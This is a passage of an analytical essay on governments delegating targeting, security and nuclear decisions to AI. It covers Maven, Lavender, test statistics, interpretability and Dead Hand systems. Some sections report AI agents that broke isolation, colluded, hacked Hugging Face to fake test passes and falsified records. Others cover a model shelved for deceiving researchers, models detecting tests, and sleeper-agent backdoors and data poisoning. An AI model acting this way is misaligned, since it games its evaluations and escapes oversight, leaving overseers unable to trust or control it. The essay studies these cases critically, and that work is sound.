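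Their accounts of the outdated data are detailed and largely consistent. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when the data reached Central Command, which ran the war. An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but noted them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

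Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*). Two of the sources said the commanders did it for "expediency". The warnings were part of the software that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the commanders' mistake was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the software was right and they overrode it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

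AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school is much less certain. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The site probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and software that compared old and new satellite images might have spotted the school. But in September, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American coverage, reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

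If that account is right, Minab involved an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound. EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site. That is compatible with the Pentagon's position that people decide on every strike. It also doesn't show that the AI misjudged anything, because a recommendation based on a false label would be wrong however good the software was. The headline by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is therefore too strong. The Bloomberg investigation that it summarises also blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

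AI may have contributed less directly, by allowing the military to attack so many places so quickly. Keating notes that the school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, or one shift for about 63 people. The Pentagon could have managed that, and because the building was a fixed target, the military had had years to review it.

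Since the strike, Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets, and Maven can now flag anomalies in the underlying intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes are probably an improvement, but Maven still can't correct the official databases, and staff now have more reason to assume that a target without a flag is safe to attack.

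### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described serving as a "rubber stamp" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that in about 10% of cases the system marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none, which would be as many as 3,700 people.

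The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute what happened to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept, which was a matter of the rules of engagement.

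Their correction is only a footnote, and nobody independent has been able to audit the approvals, so the dispute remains open. The answer affects the remedy. If officers were rubber-stamping, they needed more time and better information. If commanders had knowingly accepted a high risk of error, the officers were less to blame, but even a careful officer applying the commanders' rules would still have approved many of the same strikes, including some on people whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

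### Rules that protect the system

Governments often answer doubts about a system by requiring a person to oversee it. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies in a 2022 paper and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend software it couldn't otherwise justify by pointing to the official who reviews it, and the vendor can blame mistakes on that official.

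Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This is a demanding standard, and much human decision-making would fail it too. Green's argument shows that a legislature shouldn't treat a reviewer's presence as a reason to approve a system unless someone has measured how many errors the reviewer catches. But it doesn't show that removing the reviewer would improve a bad system.

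After an accident, the reviewer may become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, and Elish argues that the person blamed when an automated system fails protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the early blame. A light had led them to think a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close.

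A fatal accident in Arizona shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Federal investigators found that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and done too little to keep drivers attentive. Vasquez neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly and relied on her to do it well.

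A moral crumple zone also affects how reviewers behave before any accident. They will approve doubtful alarms if they expect blame only for missing a threat, and avoid overruling the computer if they expect blame only for doing so.

### When a check can work

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine. Suppose a targeting system makes 100 errors, and a reviewer with separate evidence would miss one in ten, leaving 10. If 60 of the errors come from a database that the reviewer also relies on, all 60 will pass, along with about 4 of the other 40. A second reviewer using the same database would still miss the 60. To check an intelligence report, another analyst could read the ship's manifest without seeing the chatbot's conclusion, then say what the cargo is.

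Evidence helps only if the reviewer has time to examine it. The officers in 1979 needed only a few minutes because they knew whom to call, but a targeting officer who has to compare satellite images from several years may need half an hour. An agency therefore has to limit cases to the number its reviewers have time to examine. If it doubles the machine's output without hiring more reviewers, it halves the time they have for each case, even if its written procedures stay the same.

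Training should include the machine's failures as well as its successes. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Since real errors may be too rare to keep reviewers alert, an agency could also add cases with known answers to the daily queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons. The agency could then measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which is the evidence Green wants.

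Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and they have little of it if a superior in a hurry can dismiss their warnings. One way to protect that authority would be to remove a target from the list automatically when its intelligence gets too old. Commanders could not attack the target until somebody had verified it again, so those in a hurry would have a reason to get the check done.

All of this takes up some of the time and staff that a state hoped the machine would save. A state can usually accept this for planned strikes, arrests and boardings at sea. But when a missile will arrive in a minute, no reviewer can gather separate evidence on each shot, so people have to decide beforehand where the automatic mode may operate and which aircraft it must never fire on.

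## Can a system be trusted before it is understood?

People who set the limits of an automatic mode must decide in advance how far to trust a system that nobody can fully explain. Most of their evidence comes from testing it.

### What a clean record proves

A system that fails at random once in a thousand cases will usually get through a hundred of them without a failure. Its chance of getting through 3,000 is only about 5%. In general, a system with failure rate p gets through n cases cleanly with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (A system with a higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than one time in twenty.)

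Very low rates take a long time to demonstrate, even at a checkpoint that screens 10,000 people a day:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 months |
| 1 in 4.3 million | About 13 million | 3.5 years |

The last row gives the rate at which the disaster-prone checkpoint machine described earlier would do no more harm than the human guards. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need nearly 60% more trials. If the developer retrains the model every few months, the count of trials should start again each time.

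The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will meet in use. A laboratory can turn 3,000 photographs into three million by changing the lighting and the angle, but the new images are not independent of the originals, so the true n is closer to 3,000. And if none of the originals shows a man with a fishing rod, even three million correct results are not evidence of how the system will respond to one.

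### When the tests are unlike the job

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950. If a system had responded correctly to every one, that would show only that its failure rate was below about 0.6%. Even that figure holds only if the next coup resembles past ones, and a 1960 coup in which a colonel seized a radio station is a poor guide to one with robot soldiers. War games can supply more trials, but only of situations that their designers thought of.

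Enemies also look for cases a system handles badly. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes engineers who spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

More ordinary trials don't show how a system will perform against an opponent trained to exploit it. The Go program KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself and was much stronger than any human player. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to exploit it, and that program won more than 97% of their games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. A 3/n calculation of KataGo's failure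 rate, based on its earlier record, would have been valid only for ordinary opponents.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI system could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people.

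An agency can avoid part of this problem by running a new system on live cases without acting on its output. Because the cases are real, the system has less information to distinguish the trial from actual use. This works well for screening luggage, but it is a poor way to test a system that predicts coups, because a state might wait decades for one live case.

### How much of a model can researchers read?

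If engineers could read the rules inside a model, they might find a dangerous one before it caused a failure. Until recently, most researchers were pessimistic about doing this. A neural network contains many "neurons", small units that each combine the numbers they receive into one output. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

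Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "pole". In one open language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Some neurons that look muddled have come to detect several related things. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

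In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar result by a different method, looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

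These are impressive results, but an engineer who knows what every neuron does may still be unable to explain why a model flagged a particular man. Suppose the neurons for a long thin object, dusk, a roadside and running are all active. The same four would be active for an angler hurrying home with his rod. Whether the model calls the man a gunman depends on how strongly each neuron counts, and on how thousands of others reinforce or cancel them as the signal passes through dozens of layers.

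Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. The problem is worse in bigger models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then tested this on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or part of one) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, to nearly 290,000 per token, and an intelligence report contains hundreds of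 tokens.

The 2–4% of poles that remain unexplained also matter. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so that share is between 65,000 and 130,000, more than enough to contain a rule about one politician or one city.

Outside researchers differ widely on how significant this is. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because describing most of the parts is much easier than explaining what they do together.

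Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Looking inside a model can therefore help detect trouble, but no lab can yet use it to certify that a model is safe.

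### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that courts and other institutions should use models that people can understand, rather than opaque ones, for high-stakes decisions. She had little faith in software that explains an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are.

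Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are records with meaningful entries such as age and past convictions. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. On data from a Florida county, those three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that can draw on more than 130 items.

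The bail research supports her. The algorithm that outperformed most of the mid-Atlantic judges was a simple points system, so a court can get much of a machine's accuracy without the opacity. A state that buys an opaque model for that kind of decision should have to show what it gains over a simple one.

Rudin's argument doesn't apply where nobody can build a readable model that does the job. Photographs and intercepted conversations don't arrive as a table with meaningful columns. Images are a partial exception, because her group has built image classifiers that point to similar parts of known examples. But nobody has a readable equivalent of a language model that summarises intelligence or an agent that plans a cyber operation. For those tasks, a state has to choose between using an opaque system, using a person, and leaving the task undone. London's case for relying on a tested record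 supports using the opaque system only to the extent that the tests predict how it will perform in use.

In security work, a readable rule can also be easier to evade, because a smuggler who learns a three-line rule can arrange to fall outside it. People can also read a rule and still enforce it when it is wrong, as the Australian government did with its Robodebt welfare debt scheme.

### The attack on Hugging Face

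Besides making ordinary errors, an opaque system might pursue goals of its own. The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, through a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by staff of the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

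The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible by the permitted route. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and the investigators found none that did. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions, although the falsifications they found were small experiments.

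Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a company, so they had gone rogue. But they attacked it to get a passing score, a goal that came from the test. An intelligence agency could create a similar incentive by scoring its AI agents on how many plots they uncovered, and the agents might then invent plots to raise their scores.

The incident also weakens the case for dividing power among copies of one model as a safeguard. OpenAI had separated these agents, but they still organised themselves, with some assigning work to others and some giving up their own chances of passing to help the group. Human armies are hard to misuse partly because someone may refuse or talk, and a conspiracy of 1,200 people would probably have had an informer. Almost none of the agents refused to take part, and none revealed what the group was doing.

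Checking what had happened was also difficult. The investigators had six days and far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they can't rule out that the agents deliberately deceived them. Using the same model to carry out the attack and to do most of the investigating also created an obvious risk of shared errors.

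None of this gives a failure rate for state systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype, and for the rest OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A baggage scanner that can only output a score cannot contact other scanners or break into a company. But a military cyber unit would want agents much like OpenAI's, would tell them to attack computers, and would have to remove the same filters.

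### A shelved model and worried employees

Two months later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because testing showed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal story, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

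This is good evidence that tests can catch such conduct and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of the results. It can't show how many problems the tests missed, and a model that hid its deception better might have passed.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Without published results, these accounts are weak evidence of how often the models misbehave, but better evidence that many of the people closest to the tests are not reassured by them.

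Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal prototype "not intended for release". Governments are likely to want early access to the most capable models for their security services. If they get it, they may be using the systems that most worry the developers' own staff.

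### Handlers and their dogs

Soldiers already trust trained dogs with their lives, even though they can't read a dog's mind. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque AI think of themselves as handlers of a trained animal instead of users of a tool. A handler learns from long practice what the dog does well and when it is likely to misbehave, and is also responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash.

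Wood argues that trust does not require transparency, since people trust one another without seeing into each other's heads. Using research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he divides trust into four parts: capability, reliability, sincerity and ethics. A targeting system can do well on some parts and badly on others, for example by hitting enemy vehicles every time while taking no account of the civilians beside them. A system that fired less often because it held back near civilians would look less reliable as a weapon but deserve more trust. Training matters as much as ability. A hunting dog and a guide dog will both fetch an object when told to, but the hunting dog charges over every obstacle while the guide dog keeps its owner safe.

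The proposal usefully makes a named person responsible for knowing a particular system, and it discourages the idea that anyone can operate the system after reading the manual. But familiarity may be a weaker safeguard than Wood hopes. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a 2011 study in which Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 detection dogs and their handlers search a church that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers told the handlers that paper markers in some of the rooms showed where a scent was hidden. Handlers reported at least one false alert in 123 of the 144 searches, and their beliefs affected where they reported them. The dogs may have been responding to their handlers' cues, or the handlers may have seen alerts that weren't there. Similarly, an analyst who asks a chatbot leading questions can get answers that reflect the analyst's own beliefs.

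AI also differs from a dog in ways that make a handler's experience less useful. People have lived with dogs for well over ten thousand years, and a dog stays much the same from one day to the next, whereas a software update can change a model overnight. One dog can bite only one person at a time, while an army may run thousands of copies of a model that all make the same mistake. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified the record of what they did, which dogs don't do. A handler's feel for when something is "off" is only reliable if the system isn't faking the signs the handler looks for.

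Wood accepts that the analogy with dogs is imperfect and offers it only as a starting point. He also assumes that a system is already predictable enough to use lawfully in war, so much of the problem must be solved before a handler gets involved. The leash may be the most useful part of the comparison. Handlers trust dogs they don't understand partly because they can physically limit what the dogs do, and a state can limit software by restricting what it can access.

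### Loyalties planted in advance

A system that behaves well may also contain a backdoor. Its maker, or an intruder who gets into the maker's computers, could train it to behave normally until a secret trigger appears, such as a phrase or a date, and then to serve whoever planted the backdoor.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the largest models against examples designed to provoke the behaviour, the models got better at recognising the real trigger, and the behaviour stayed hidden unless that trigger appeared.

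Ordinary testing is almost useless for finding a hidden trigger, because the 3/n rule covers only the kinds of input that testers try. Eight random letters can form about 209 billion different triggers. A tester who tried a thousand a second would need more than six years to try them all, and would also have to recognise the disloyal behaviour when it appeared. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if standard digital signatures are secure, a maker can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing from outside will find.

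Inspecting the model directly is more promising. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The method needs a clean original, so it could expose an intruder's tampering with a finished model but not a loyalty the maker built in from the start, because no clean version would exist. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide that knowledge instead of removing it. A state should therefore be cautious when a supplier claims to have trained something out of a model.

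Testers' access to a system greatly affects what they can learn about it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams tried to discover the hidden aim of a model that their colleagues had trained. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Many government customers have no more access than the fourth team had.

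States can't read the minds of their human officers either. CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying for Moscow. Intelligence services manage that risk by limiting what any one officer can see and do. The same approach would help with AI, although a model that works against the state would be present everywhere the state had installed it, while a human officer can be in only one place at a time.

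Buying from a second supplier would reduce that danger, since an attacker would have to corrupt both models. But suppliers train their models on much of the same public text. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could create a backdoor in models of several sizes. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few documents could plant something as complicated as a loyalty. If they could, one set of poisoned web pages might corrupt both suppliers' models.

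## Can a state hold back when its rivals delegate?

A state moves more slowly if it tests a system properly, buys from a second supplier and gives reviewers time to think. An official who wants to skip these precautions can argue that a rival will skip them and win. How good that argument is depends on why the state wants to delegate. It may have more decisions to make than its staff can handle, or need to make a particular decision faster than a person can. It may also want an enemy to believe a threat that no sane leader would carry out.

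### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can make up for a shortage of staff. It compares Maven's twenty users with a targeting cell of more than two thousand people. The study, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who worked on Maven.

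The twenty matched the older cell in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, which don't hide among civilians. The study compared the groups' efficiency, so it doesn't show which would choose the wrong target less often. Kahn and colleagues cite it for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but its well-known hundredfold figure is a cut in staff.

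According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have hit without it. An army that kept its old methods would be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy this fast.

A state could adopt software like Maven and still hold back, because much of the time it saves was never spent on judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, 3% is about 14 minutes. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could examine about 33 times as many targets with the same care. Even with twice as long on each target, the analyst could examine about 16 times as many as before.

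Probasco reports that the American army's leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of twenty people split these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is too little time to discover that a building has become a school, as the strike on Minab showed.

### Seconds for defence, hours for retaliation

A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second may come over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew less than 90 seconds to respond. A missile three times as fast gives them less than 30. A navy that required a person to approve every shot would lose ships, so it can't reasonably refuse to delegate these decisions. It also has less need to refuse, because a gun that defends one ship can't destroy a city.

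Nuclear retaliation seems to have a similar deadline. A missile from a Russian silo would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After officers had checked the warning, the president might have less than ten minutes to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them.

But a president who let those ten minutes pass could still retaliate. The United States has 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and keeps several of them hidden at sea. The president could wait for hours to learn whether any warheads had landed and who had sent them. Devastating retaliation would deter an enemy almost as much if it came a day later. The ten-minute deadline therefore comes mostly from a policy of being ready to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association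 wants nuclear-armed states to agree to move away from prompt retaliation, which would relieve the time pressure without faster computers.

Waiting is harder for a state without submarines that can survive an attack, and it might become harder for everyone. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers. They also describe the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent search. They add that even an unfounded fear might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

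AI could also give leaders more time without taking over any part of the launch decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so operators have fewer false tracks to rule out. Other programs could look for odd sensor readings that suggest a broken part. Agahi warns that software that detects launches well may still lack the political context to judge whether a launch is an attack.

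### What Perimeter left to people

Soviet leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. In the mid-1980s they put into service a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Once someone had activated it, a network of sensors watched for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
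2. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it assumed the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The officer could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the order to the surviving missile forces. The machine determined who had the authority to launch, but people decided when to activate it and whether to fire. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman recounts that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

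Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later said that leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. But the system was no use as a threat, because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

### The case for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own AI system to detect an attack and carry out responses that the president had chosen beforehand. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles could shorten the warning of an attack until a president had no time to respond. They also argued that an enemy that knew about the system would have no hope of escaping retaliation by striking first, so ideally the system would never have to fire. The pair have since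 argued that the need is greater than ever, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

Submarines are a good answer to the worry about time, but they don't fully answer the worry about leadership, because a submarine can survive an attack that leaves nobody to give it orders. Britain deals with this by having each new prime minister write letters to the submarine commanders, who open them only if the government has been destroyed. The prime minister makes the decision in advance and a crew carries it out, so Britain gets much of what Lowther and McGiffin want without giving a machine the power to launch.

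The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation "highly risky" and says states should avoid it. Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons. Hackers might trigger the system or disable it. Developers have almost no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. It could also act too fast for anyone to correct, as automated trading programs did in 2010 when they temporarily wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. A learned system would be worse than Perimeter in one respect, since engineers could at least list the conditions that would trigger Perimeter.

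AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that delegating nuclear decisions to AI is politically unrealistic. Voters would punish an elected leader who suggested it, and dictators are even less willing to give up important decisions. This is reassuring about machines that would overrule a living leader, but less so about a system like Perimeter, because a dictator would keep full control until his death.

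### Can a machine make a threat believable?

Perimeter was a defensive system, but an aggressor might also gain from automation. It is hard to convincingly threaten a nuclear-armed enemy with nuclear attack, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine does something similar, since a computer won't hold back from a suicidal attack unless someone has programmed it to.

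Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

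| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Up 12.3 percentage points | Also up | No real change (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down; strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | No significant change | Support for defying it down about 9 points |
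| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Also up | No significant change |

The 2024 public survey used milder wording, which omitted the statement that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. This may explain why one result weakened.

The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. The theory was that automation would make people back down by making them believe the threat. The MPs were less willing to defy Putin when the threat was automated, but no more convinced that he would use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 117 MPs.

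Automating the threat had no significant effect on support for higher military spending or nuclear disarmament among respondents to the first survey, so it didn't seem to produce the backlash that the researchers expected. But defiance was still common, with 42% to 47% of those respondents supporting the use of force whichever threat they read.

The experiment also gave Putin an advantage he would lack in reality, because all participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real target might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. The more convincingly a leader rules out an off switch, the less he can do about a false alarm. Neither side wins if both give up the ability to back down.

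Schwartz and Horowitz strongly oppose building such systems. Their results are modest evidence that a reckless leader could gain from one in a crisis, and weaker evidence that the gain would be large.

### Working out the break-even point

Even a state that wants only to deter an attack has to weigh the attacks that automated retaliation would prevent against the wars it might start. Suppose, using invented figures, that the state has a 0.10% chance of suffering a nuclear attack each year, and that automated retaliation would cut this to 0.05%. Suppose also that a false launch would do as much harm as an attack, which is plausible because the other side would probably retaliate.

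| | Chance of attack | Chance of false launch | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.10% | – | 0.10% |
| Reliable automation | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Break-even | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Unreliable automation | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

Automation is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of a false launch by less than 0.05 percentage points, or one extra false launch in 2,000 years. The limit applies to the added risk because people might also launch by mistake. If a false launch were twice as bad as an attack, the limit would fall to 0.025 percentage points.

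By the 3/n rule for clean test records, a system would have to run for 6,000 years without a false launch to show that it met the 0.05% limit. The benefit is just as hard to establish. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack in the roughly 77 years since a second country got the bomb. For a single state, a record that short can rule out a yearly chance of attack above about 4%, but it can't distinguish 0.10% from 0.05%.

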